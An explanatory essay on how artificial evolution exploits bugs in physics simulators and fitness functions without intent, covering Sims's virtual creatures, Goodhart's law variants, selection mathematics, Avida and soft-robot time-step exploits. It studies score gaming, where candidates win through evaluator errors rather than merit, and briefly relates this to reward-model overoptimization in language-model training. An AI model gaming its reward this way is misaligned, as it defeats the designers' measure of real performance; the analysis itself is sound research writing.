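# How artificial evolution exploits simulator and fitness-function bugs without intent

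## Evolutionary search, its evaluator, and the question of intent

Artificial evolution is a way of searching for designs by computer. A program generates a batch of candidates, scores each one automatically, and builds the next batch from altered copies of the best scorers. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher, used the method to breed virtual creatures that moved fast over land. He had to guard against creatures that reached high speeds by falling over, because a tall body gains a lot of speed as it topples and his program measured speed.

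*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, the work of more than 50 researchers, chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. Some concern a badly chosen scoring rule, and others a bug that the search exposed. The rest describe solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled solutions in nature. Because the organizers selected what they call a "greatest hits" collection, it shows that such results occur in many laboratories but not how often. The stories also invite words like "outsmarting", which Lehman and colleagues put in quotation marks. Whether such words apply depends on how the search works.

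### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a common form of artificial evolution, and one cycle of Sims's system illustrates how it works. A candidate is one design, program or creature that the search tries out. In Sims's system, each candidate is a creature made of rigid blocks connected by joints, with a small network of "neurons" that reads sensors and applies forces at the joints. The program stores a description of each creature as a graph. The nodes specify the parts (their size, joint type and neurons), and the connections specify how the parts attach to one another.

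The program starts with 300 randomly generated graphs. It grows a creature from each one and gives a score of zero to any that has too many parts or whose parts persistently overlap. It then places each remaining creature in a simulated world for perhaps ten seconds of virtual time and computes a score from how it moved.

Next comes selection. The best-scoring fifth, 60 creatures, survive into the next generation, and their offspring fill the other 240 places. The higher a survivor's score, the more offspring the program makes from it. It makes them in three ways:

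- For about 40% of offspring, the program copies one parent's graph and mutates the copy. It nudges numbers up or down at random, with small adjustments more likely than large ones, and it sometimes adds a part or points a connection somewhere else.
- For about 30%, it lines up the nodes of two parents and copies from one, switching to the other at one or more points along the row.
- For the remaining 30%, it grafts a piece of one parent's graph onto the other's.

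The program sometimes mutates the offspring of two parents as well, at a lower rate. It then scores the new creatures and repeats the cycle. Sims ran each evolution for 50 to 100 generations.

A run of 100 generations requires about 24,060 evaluations, with 300 for the first generation and 240 for each of the 99 that follow. A run of 50 generations requires about 12,060. These figures assume that survivors keep their old scores, and they are approximate because Sims's program cut short the trials of creatures that were doing badly and skipped some slow simulations. At ten seconds each, 24,060 trials amount to about 67 hours of simulated movement. Sims reports that a run of this size took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

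Nobody watched those trials. Sims considered having a user score the creatures by eye but decided it would take too much patience, so he inspected the most successful creatures after each evolution had finished. Until then, the score that the program computed was the only measure of a creature's quality.

### Score and merit

The evaluator is the part of the program that produces this number. It consists of the simulator, the fitness function and the code that runs the test. The simulator computes how a candidate behaves in the modelled world, including how its blocks fall, collide and rub against the ground. The fitness function turns that behaviour into a score. For a legged robot, Lehman and colleagues give the distance it walks before it falls as an example of an intuitive fitness function. The code that runs the test decides how long a trial lasts and which candidates to reject beforehand.

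The evaluator gives each candidate a score, which usually tracks its merit, meaning how well it does what the designer wanted. Only the score exists inside the computer. Sims's rule for swimming shows how much work it can take to keep score and merit together. He started from the distance that the creature's centre of mass travelled per unit of time. He then used the greatest distance from the starting point, to favour swimming in a straight line over swimming in circles. He also gave extra weight to speed in the last phase of the test, so that a creature could not win with one strong push at the start. Each change narrowed a gap between score and merit, and was possible because somebody had thought of that gap.

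An exploit is a candidate, or a behaviour of a candidate, that scores high because of an error in the evaluator rather than on merit. The error may be in the simulator's physics or in the fitness function, which may reward the wrong thing even when the physics is right. This definition does not refer to what the candidate or the search was trying to do.

### Blind variation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, gives three conditions under which evolution will occur: replication, variation, and differences in fitness. Sims's program meets them by copying graphs, changing the copies at random, and letting high scorers have more offspring. Evolution can run in a computer because the conditions require no particular material. They also don't require foresight or goals.

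The psychologist Donald Campbell had applied a similar idea to creative thought in a 1960 paper. He described thinking as "blind variation and selective retention", in which people produce trial ideas without knowing which will succeed and keep the ones that do. His account became influential and contentious, partly because of the word "blind". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out that Campbell never defined it precisely, offering only examples and a few suggested criteria. Campbell did not cite Darwin, and he never required the variations to be random. Many years later he tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term did not catch on.

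Biologists use "blind" in a sharper sense. *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2010) explains it with a definition from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Suppose a gene has two variants, *A* and *a*. Let *u* be the probability of a mutation from *A* to *a*, *v* the probability of a mutation from *a* to *A*, and *w* the fitness of each variant. Mutation is directed if *u* > *v* because *w*(*a*) > *w*(*A*). In every other case it is undirected, or blind. Some mutations can therefore be far more common than others and still be blind, as long as higher fitness is not the reason. Kronfeldner faults a sentence of Campbell's for obscuring this point, because it suggests that a correct trial must be no more likely than an incorrect one.

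Variation in a genetic algorithm is blind when the algorithm makes changes without any information about which of them will raise the score. Sims's mutations are blind in this sense. Small changes are more likely than large ones, but that holds for every creature and every task, whether or not a small change would help. The score determines which graphs the program copies and how many times, but it has no influence on how the random changes alter each copy.

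Campbell's later term, "unjustified", is broader than "blind". A variation is unjustified if nobody knows in advance that it will prove worthwhile, which is true of both a random mutation and an engineer's educated guess. The guess is not blind in the biologist's sense, because the engineer chooses it for looking likely to work. Critics of Campbell, including Kronfeldner, argue that human thinking is guided in this way. Their objection does not apply to genetic algorithms, where a random number generator produces the changes and only selection guides the search.

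Blind changes can produce something that looks aimed. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, give the example of gravel on a road, which tends to end up along the edges. The stones have no bias toward the edge. Passing tyres keep moving them, and any that land at the edge stay there because the tyres do not reach them. An explanation by goals or purposes, they note, needs an agent capable of having them. The gravel needs only movement and a place where movement stops. In an evolutionary run, mutations supply the movement, and designs with high scores are kept, whatever the reason for the score.

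### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide such failures into four kinds. They call the person who selects on the measure the regulator. In evolutionary search, the regulator is the designer, the measure is the score, and the goal is merit.

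*Regressional* failure occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. *Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Causal* failure occurs when the regulator's action breaks the relation, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. *Adversarial* failure occurs when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the relation. In a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

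All four kinds involve a regulator with a goal, but only the adversarial kind requires a second party with a goal of its own. Sources differ somewhat on how active that party must be. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), for example, applies the term to a system that actively manipulates the measure. The regressional and extremal kinds need only selection pressure, and Manheim and Garrabrant name evolutionary selection as one form of it. Under the taxonomy, then, a measure can fail without anyone working against it.

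### A working sense of intent

A narrow sense of "intent" is enough to sort these cases. An agent exploits an evaluator with intent when it chooses an action because its model of the evaluator predicts that the action will score well without merit. A model of the evaluator is an internal representation of how scores are produced that can predict the score of an untried action. The cobra breeders in the story had intent in this sense. They knew that the officials paid for dead snakes, worked out that a farmed snake would earn as much as a wild one, and started farming snakes for that reason.

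Sims's creatures never compare two courses of action by the scores they would produce. A creature's sensors measure the angles of its joints, contact with the ground or with its own body, and in some tests the direction of a light, but not its speed or score. The evolutionary program uses the score only after the creature's trial is over. Some of the creature's neurons hold a changing internal state, but that state serves to time a paddle stroke or steer toward a light.

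The algorithm that selects the creatures handles their scores, but it has no way to distinguish an exploit from an honest success. It receives one number per candidate, ranks the numbers, and copies the graphs at the top. It keeps no record of why a graph scored well, so a creature that walks and a creature that topples are treated the same if their scores are equal. To pick an action because it scores well without merit, the program would need some representation of merit, and it has none because the designer's idea of merit was never written into it.

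The algorithm makes predictions only in a limited sense. Sims's program estimated scores while a trial was still running and stopped the trials of creatures unlikely to survive, but it was extrapolating from the movement of a creature it was already testing. The population could also be seen as a prediction, because its graphs descend from high scorers and their offspring will probably score well too. A population does accumulate information about what the evaluator rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. But the program can use that information only by making more copies and testing them. It cannot use the population to estimate the score of an untried design, let alone to judge that the score would be undeserved.

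Lehman and colleagues write that evolution in general "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". Researchers can check this claim for a genetic algorithm by reading its program, without guessing about hidden states of mind.

The falling creatures show that variation and selection can produce an exploit without intent, since neither the creatures nor the search intended anything. But that exploit relied only on the fact that tall things fall, so it does not show whether blind search can also find exploits that take several exact steps, each useless without the others. A run like Sims's has about 24,000 trials, and how far the search gets with them depends on how the score changes at the intermediate steps.

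## How selecting on a score also selects errors in the score

Selection in a genetic algorithm acts only on the score, and the score contains the evaluator's mistakes as well as the candidate's merit. The mixture is easier to study if one writes every score as a sum:

score = merit + error

Error is the difference between the evaluator's score and the score the designer would have given after watching the candidate closely. It can be positive or negative. Some error is luck, as when a random starting position happens to suit one creature, and a copy of that creature gets no benefit from it. Other error comes from fixed features of the evaluator, such as a flaw in the simulated physics. A copy that behaves the same way under the same flaw gets the same undeserved points, so this error can build up over generations. Exploits depend on this repeatable error, and from here on "error" refers only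 to it.

### Splitting a gain into merit and error

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, gives the effect of selection on the average of any trait. Suppose each candidate has a trait value *z* and leaves *w* copies of itself in the next generation. The new average of *z* is the average of *w* × *z* divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the old average of *z* leaves:

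change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average of *w*

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The full equation has a second term for any average difference between parents and offspring. That term is usually negative in a real run because most random changes are harmful. This version omits it to isolate the effect of selection.

The trait *z* can be the score, the merit or the error. The score is the sum of merit and error, and covariances add, so the gains in merit and error sum exactly to the gain in score. If merit and error are independent and normally distributed, each one's share of the gain equals its share of the heritable variance.

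For example, suppose merit has a variance of 1 and error a variance of 0.25. The score then has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. If a program keeps the top fifth of candidates, the survivors' average score lies 1.40 standard deviations above the population's, a figure that breeders call the selection intensity. The average score therefore rises by 1.40 × 1.118, or 1.57. Merit has 80% of the variance and accounts for 1.25 of that rise, while error accounts for 0.31. (The parts fall just short of the total because of rounding.)

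The two variances are invented for illustration, and the results come from the formula, not from an experiment. The calculation assumes normal distributions, independence, fully heritable score differences, and the same number of offspring for every survivor. Sims's program gave more offspring to higher scorers, so its selection intensity was somewhat higher than 1.40.

Selection alone would keep the split at 80 to 20 in later generations, because ranking candidates by score does not change how much merit goes with a given score. New variation can change the split. As candidates approach the best real performance their design allows, mutations affect merit less, while exploiting a flaw in the evaluator may still raise the score as much as before. If merit's variance shrinks to 0.1 and error's stays at 0.25, error accounts for 71% of each gain in score. A designer who watches only the scores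 would still see the average rise by 0.83 per generation, but only 0.24 of that is merit.

Merit and error may also depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two normal variables with variances *a* (here, merit) and *b* (error) and covariance *c*. They show that if selection keeps only candidates above a high threshold, the survivors' average merit approaches this fraction of the threshold:

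(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

When *c* = 0, this ratio is merit's share of the variance, which is 80% in the first example. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for cases where merit varies more than error does. The Price equation gives the same ratio for merit's share of a gain in the average score, whichever varies more, and the ratio can be negative when error varies more. In the late stage of the example, merit has a variance of 0.1 and error has a variance of 0.25. If the two trade off strongly, with a covariance of −0.12, each one-point rise in the average score consists of a 1.18-point rise in error and a 0.18-point fall in merit. This can happen when the changes that add error use up something the task needs, such as a creature's limited number of joints.

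### The chance of coming across an exploit

The split applies to errors that candidates already have to different degrees. With many exploits, though, a candidate either triggers the bug or doesn't, and there may be no candidates that trigger it at the start of a run. Selection can favour the exploit only after the search has found it.

Suppose that a random candidate is an exploit with probability *p*. One try misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent tries all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one hit is therefore:

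1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A 100-generation run of Sims's system tests 24,060 candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, the chance that the run includes at least one is 91%. If one in a million is, the chance is 2.4%. An engineer who tried 100 designs by hand would have a 1% chance of finding an exploit at the one-in-10,000 rate. This is one reason automated search turns up faults that ordinary use of a simulator does not.

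Evolved candidates are not independent tries, because offspring resemble their parents. A population may never come near the designs that trigger a bug, or it may start close to them. The formula is therefore a benchmark for the effect of the number of tries alone, and evolution may be more or less likely to find the bug.

Once the search has found an exploit, selection can spread it quickly. Suppose a program keeps 60 survivors and divides 240 offspring among them in proportion to score. If one survivor uses the exploit and scores 59 times as much as each of the others, it will be the parent of half the offspring.

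### What partial credit adds

If an exploit requires 20 yes-or-no settings to all be correct, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, so random search would need about a million tries on average to find it. A run of 24,060 random tries would have a 2.3% chance of success.

Evolution can do far better than this if the score rises along the way. Computer scientists in runtime analysis, the mathematical study of how long a search takes, have measured the difference on a very simple algorithm, which Lehre and Oliveto (2017) describe in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps one parent, a string of *n* bits. At each step it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. On average one bit flips per copy, but more than a third of copies are unchanged.

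Suppose first that the score is the number of correct settings, so every correct setting earns partial credit. Sudholt (2011), in *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time*, reviews a proof that adds up the waiting times from one score to the next. If *i* of the 20 settings are already right, a mutation can raise the score by flipping any one of the 20 − *i* wrong bits and leaving the rest alone. The chance of that is at least (20 − *i*)/(20*e*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the average wait is at most 20*e*/(20 − *i*) evaluations. That is less than 3 evaluations when every setting is wrong and about 54 when only one is. For *n* settings the waits add up to at most

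*e* × *n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≤ *e* × *n* × (ln *n* + 1)

For 20 settings, the right-hand side is about 217 evaluations. This upper limit is higher than the average partly because it assumes the search starts with every setting wrong, while a random string has about half of them right. A sharper formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives an average of about 130. This is close to the best that blind mutation can do. Sudholt proves that, for algorithms that vary candidates only by flipping bits, no scoring rule with a single best string makes that string easier to find than this one does.

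Without partial credit, the score is zero unless all 20 settings are right. Researchers call this problem the needle in a haystack. Lehre and Oliveto point out that the algorithm cannot gather any information about where the needle is, because every other string has the same score. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a 1999 result that the same one-parent algorithm needs about 1.58 × 2^*n* evaluations for *n* settings. For 20 settings that is roughly 1.66 million, which is worse than random guessing. The factor of 1.58 is what one would expect if more than a third of the evaluations go to unchanged copies. Changing only how the evaluator scores incomplete candidates therefore raises the algorithm's average from at most 217 evaluations to over a million.

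Many real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each correct setting raises the score until only a few remain, and those few raise it only when all of them are right. How long the search takes then depends on whether getting only some of these last settings right leaves the score unchanged or lowers it.

If the score stays the same, the algorithm can wander among equally good strings until it hits the target. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) describes a result that the expected time in this case is the number of strings on the level stretch multiplied by the average wait for a mutation of suitable size. If the score drops, the algorithm rejects every intermediate string, so a single mutation has to flip all the remaining bits and no others. According to Doerr, such a jump over *k* bits takes time of order *n*^*k*. The table applies these rules to 20 settings. The figures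 in the middle column are rough because the rule behind them becomes exact only for long strings.

| Last settings that must all be right before the score rises | Average evaluations if partial sets leave the score unchanged | Average evaluations if partial sets lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 53 |
| 2 | 370 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 19,000 |
| 4 | 9,700 | 364,000 |

In 24,060 evaluations, the algorithm would have about a 72% chance of finding an improvement that requires changing three settings at once, where changing only some of them lowers the score. If the improvement requires four changes, the chance falls to 6%.

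An evaluator can give partial credit by accident. Sims's falling creatures scored slightly higher with each small increase in height. Similarly, if an evaluator's error grows smoothly with some feature of the design, a search can exploit it through small changes that each raise the score. If an error appears only when several exact conditions coincide, the search has to find them by luck, unless the evaluator happens to reward some of them for other reasons.

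### The evolution of EQU in Avida

These theorems concern an algorithm with one parent and a score designed for mathematical convenience. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tests the same idea in a full evolving population. The experiment used Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors, and compete for processing time. It is relevant to exploits because it tests whether blind variation can assemble a behaviour from many parts that are useless alone, although the function it studied was one the researchers wanted and so was not itself an exploit.

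Each program in Avida is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical ancestors and ran it for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. A program gained extra processing time, and so could reproduce faster, if it performed any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32.

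To perform EQU, a program must read two 32-bit strings and output a third that has a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ. A program that gets even one bit wrong receives no reward. The instruction set contains only one logical operator, and EQU requires using it at least five times, coordinated with instructions that move data. The shortest program the researchers could write for the task had 19 instructions.

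EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. In a second set of 50, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. The second set tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones per population against 12.2 million, because its programs tended to be smaller and reproduce faster. The rewards for simpler functions therefore made a large difference, but the result does not prove that EQU was impossible without them, since zero successes out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Random search is impractical even for the shortest programs, because there are about 5.6 × 10^70 possible sequences of 50 instructions.

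No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers ran ten further populations under each of 36 reward schemes, each of which gave no reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%), compared with 46% when all the functions were rewarded. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Removing one step on the way to an exploit may not block it, because in Avida there were many other routes.

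Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage step by step. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these, a mutation that destroyed the program's ability to perform a simpler function called NAND, came immediately before the mutation that produced EQU. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first program that could perform EQU, and the program lost EQU. Of the 23 successful populations, five had a harmful mutation just before the one that produced EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

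The one-parent algorithm rejects any copy that scores below its parent, so it can cross a gap only in a single jump. A population can sometimes cross the same gap in smaller steps. In Avida, a damaged program may survive long enough to produce a few offspring, and one of them may carry the mutation that makes the damage beneficial. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested whether this matters in general by running Avida populations with harmful mutations disallowed. Populations without this restriction reached higher fitness.

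In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program that could perform EQU differed from its parent by a single mutation. But in the lineage that the researchers traced, the first such program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 also served simpler functions. The lineage's history shows that mutation supplied most of the parts before EQU appeared, when they were useful for something else or for nothing. Someone who looked only at the finished program might well think it had been planned, since almost every part seems to serve the whole.

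*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* argues that Avida's rewards are unrealistically large, because fitness gains on this scale are extremely rare in nature. It reports that when the rewards are smaller, chance outweighs the effect of mutations that change fitness by about 20% or less. This may be a fair objection about biology, but a faulty evaluator can multiply a candidate's score many times over, whether or not such gains are common in nature. A program that ranks candidates and keeps the top fifth can also act on very small differences in score, as long as the score has little noise in it. Reward size still affects how easily partial credit works, and a reward too small to stand out from the evaluator's noise gives the search little to follow.

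### When error has a heavier tail than merit

The first example assumed that merit and error both follow bell curves, in which extreme values are very rare. An evaluator's errors need not follow a bell curve. Most may be tiny, while a few candidates trigger a fault that produces an enormous score.

Suppose merit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and one candidate in 10,000, regardless of its merit, triggers a bug that adds 1,000 points to its score. The table shows what happens as selection becomes stricter. The numbers are again invented and assume a very large population.

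| Share of candidates kept | Share of survivors that use the bug | Average merit of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 1.40 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| 0.02% | 50% | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

Mild selection works well because most survivors score highly without exploiting the bug. Stricter selection raises the survivors' average merit up to a point, then lowers it as candidates that exploit the bug take up more of the places. When only one candidate in 10,000 survives, all the survivors exploit the bug, and their average merit is the same as that of candidates picked at random.

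El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show when this happens in general. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which correspond to merit and error, and assume that the two are independent. What happens to the goal among the top-scoring fraction as that fraction shrinks depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls off.

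If merit and error are both normal, the score gradually becomes less informative as selection narrows to the top candidates. In the first example above, the correlation between score and merit is 0.89 across the whole population, 0.68 among the top fifth, and 0.53 among the top 1%. Harder selection still helps, because it keeps raising the average merit of the selected candidates.

When merit has a ceiling, however, the outcome depends on the distribution of the error. If the error follows an exponential distribution, merit rises and then levels off as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, because further selection neither raises nor lowers merit. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, merit rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the level it would have had with no selection. They call this the strong form.

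Merit falls because, when a power-law error exceeds some level, the average excess is proportional to that level. A candidate with low merit needs a larger error to clear the threshold than one with high merit, so when it does clear the threshold, it tends to do so by more. The survivors with the least merit therefore tend to have the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when the error has this kind of tail. If score and merit correlate at 0.99 across all candidates, selecting less than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Taking the single best candidate from a run of 24,060 is far more selective than that. The rule does not transfer exactly, because evolved candidates do not come from one fixed distribution. Even so, a very close overall match between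 score and merit gives little assurance about the top scorer.

When merit and error both follow power laws, the effect of strict selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If merit does, the correlation between score and merit among the top candidates approaches 1, so strict selection is a very good way to find merit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce text that gets a high reward from a second model trained on human judgements. The paper proves two results about selecting everything above a threshold, which is close to what a genetic algorithm does when it keeps its best scorers. If error has a heavy tail and merit's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average merit of whatever passes returns to the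 population average as the threshold rises. If error has a very light tail and merit has no upper limit, average merit rises without limit.

When a score is the sum of merit and an independent error with a much heavier tail, an extremely high score almost always comes from a very large error. Such a score therefore gives almost no information about merit.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They also looked for it in two reward models, which supply the reward in this kind of training. When they used one of them to score 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model, the rewards were roughly normally distributed. That model's scores for random strings of text were less clear, but overall the results pointed to light tails. This is reassuring for those two models, but it is little evidence about physics simulators, where a single division by a number close to zero can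 produce a huge value.

Both papers assume that error is independent of merit, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems not to hold in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case without this independence, in which the candidates with the lowest merit have the heaviest-tailed errors and stricter selection pushes average merit down without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption, in a case where merit cannot fall below zero and candidates with less merit tend to have larger errors. Selection then drives merit towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts the survivors' average merit to a quarter in one version of their model, and to a sixteenth in a version with a lighter tail. This reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails are worse, and shows that the link between error and merit can matter as much as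 the tail. Exploits in evolved designs often have such a link, because a creature that spends its ten seconds triggering a physics fault has little time left to walk.

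## Errors in simulated physics

A physics simulator divides time into short steps. At the start of each step, it calculates the forces on every part of a creature and uses them to estimate where the parts will be at the end. Many physics exploits rely on errors that arise during a step. Two of the best-known examples come from Sims's virtual creatures.

### Twitching swimmers

Sims scored some of his creatures on how fast they swam. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used the Euler method, which treats each body part's velocity and acceleration as constant during each time step. The method worked well for typical movements, but its errors could build up during faster motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors gave them extra energy that let them swim at unrealistic speeds.

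A weight on a frictionless spring shows where such energy can come from. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its resting point, *v* its velocity, *ω* the rate of its swing in radians per second, and *h* the length of a time step. The spring accelerates the weight by −*ω*²*x*. One Euler step then gives:

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*

The energy per unit of mass is (*v*² + *ω*²*x*²)/2. When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing *xv* cancel, which leaves:

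new energy = (1 + (*ωh*)²) × old energy

A real frictionless spring keeps the same energy forever, but the simulated one gains energy at every step. On the way out, for example, the weight moves at the same speed for the whole step, while a real spring would already be slowing it down. The table shows how much energy the weight gains over a ten-second trial of 300 steps.

| *ωh* | Time for one full swing | Energy after 300 steps, compared with the start |
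|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 seconds | 1.03 times |
| 0.03 | 7 seconds | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 2.1 seconds | 20 times |
| 0.2 | 1.05 seconds | 129,000 times |

These figures illustrate an ideal spring and are not measurements of Sims's simulator. His creatures moved mostly by muscle forces and lost energy to the water, but a spring force did push a joint back when it bent past its limit.

Over a time *t*, the spring's energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(*ω*²*ht*). Doubling the swing rate quadruples the exponent, while halving the time step only halves it. If drag drains energy at a rate *c*, the error adds energy faster than drag removes it once *ω* exceeds √(*c*/*h*). Slower movements still lose energy overall and look realistic, which fits the report that the method worked well for typical motion.

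This kind of error can reward each small improvement, because even below the threshold it cancels some of the drag, so a slightly faster twitch leaves a creature with slightly more energy. Ordinary mutations could make a twitch faster by changing the signal that drove a joint or by shrinking the part attached to it. A lighter weight on the same spring swings faster, since *ω*² is the spring's stiffness divided by the mass. A block with sides 4.6 times shorter has about a hundredth of the mass and swings ten times as fast, which is the difference between the first and third rows of the table. Sims also set a muscle's maximum strength by the largest cross-section of the two parts it joined, so a small part on a large body could have a very strong muscle.

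To use this exploit, a creature needed a small part on a joint and a rapidly changing signal to drive it, which the oscillators in Sims's standard set of neurons could supply. The creature had no representation of the simulator's time step or integration method. It would have sent the same signals to its joints in an accurate simulator, but the twitching would have earned it much less fitness there.

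The simulator that Sims described in 1994 used a different method, fourth-order Runge–Kutta, which samples the forces at several points within each step. For the spring at *ωh* = 0.1, the classic version of this method changes the energy by about four millionths over 300 steps. Sims's version also estimated its own error and adjusted the step length to match, so if a creature's faster twitching caused larger errors, the simulator would take shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues say only that Sims patched the bug, but the change of method would be enough to explain how.

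### Jumpers and colliding corners

Some of Sims's creatures also exploited an error in the collision code. He scored jumping by the greatest height that a creature's lowest part reached, and these creatures reached great heights without a strong jump. When they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the error threw them into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare them to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

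A simulator needs special rules for collisions because its time steps can leave two solid objects overlapping. Sims's published version handled fast collisions with instantaneous impulses and slow ones with temporary springs that pushed the overlapping parts apart. Either rule can add energy if the code misjudges how deep the overlap is or which way to push. The direction is hard to judge near corners, where a small change in position can change which face of a block is the nearest way out. The published version also shortened any time step that would have let parts overlap by more than a set tolerance.

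The jumpers probably got less partial credit than the swimmers, since a pair of corners either sets off the error or doesn't. But finding the error may not have taken much luck. A population of 300 creatures flailing for ten seconds each produces many self-collisions, and in an early generation, when few creatures can leave the ground, one that launched itself by accident would rank near the top. To launch itself, a creature needed two parts with corners that could meet and a movement that brought them together in the right way. Its contact sensors registered a touch on a face of a part, but they did not distinguish touching itself from touching the ground, and they carried no information about the force that the collision code would apply.

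Sims warned in the 1994 publication that any bugs that leak energy, and any round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, but not the most practical one. The web page for his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994) links to a collection of "bloopers" that shows some of the cheats.

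### Soft robots and the length of the time step

Twenty years later, evolving creatures exploited a simulator's choice of time step. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cubic cells, each empty, muscle or passive tissue. Most robots could have up to 1,000 cells. Each run kept a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations and scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. They used VoxCAD, a soft-body simulator that Hiller and Lipson (2012) described in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*.

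VoxCAD saved computing time by estimating how coarsely it could simulate each robot. It treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. Lehman and colleagues report that robots evolved to have only a few cells, so the simulator gave them long time steps. In one long step, a robot's bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

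The energy in those pushes has the same source as the energy of the Euler spring. Suppose a cell of mass *m* reaches the ground at speed *v* just as a time step begins. By the end of the step, it has sunk to a depth *vh*, still moving at full speed. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, that spring now holds energy *k*(*vh*)²/2. A real cell would slow down as it compressed the spring, but the simulated cell still has all its motion energy, *mv*²/2, so the spring's energy is extra. The gain, as a share of the motion energy, is *kh*²/*m*, which is (*ωh*)² again. This is the worst case, since a cell that reaches the ground partway through a step sinks less by the end of it.

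*Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) used a related soft-body engine, Voxelyze, to simulate robots with cells one centimetre wide. Each time step lasted 0.000453 seconds, so four seconds of movement took 8,831 steps. A cell moving at ten centimetres per second could sink at most 0.045 millimetres into an obstacle during one step. With steps ten times as long, it could sink ten times as far and gain up to a hundred times as much energy.

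Evolution could also reach this exploit gradually. If the length of the step depended on the number of cells, a robot that lost some cells would get a slightly longer step, sink slightly deeper and be pushed slightly harder. In one published experiment, Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance by a penalty for size, so that a robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cells kept 60% of its score and one with ten cells would keep 99%. In a simulator that still had the flaw, that rule would reward shrinking even before the vibration moved the robot any farther.

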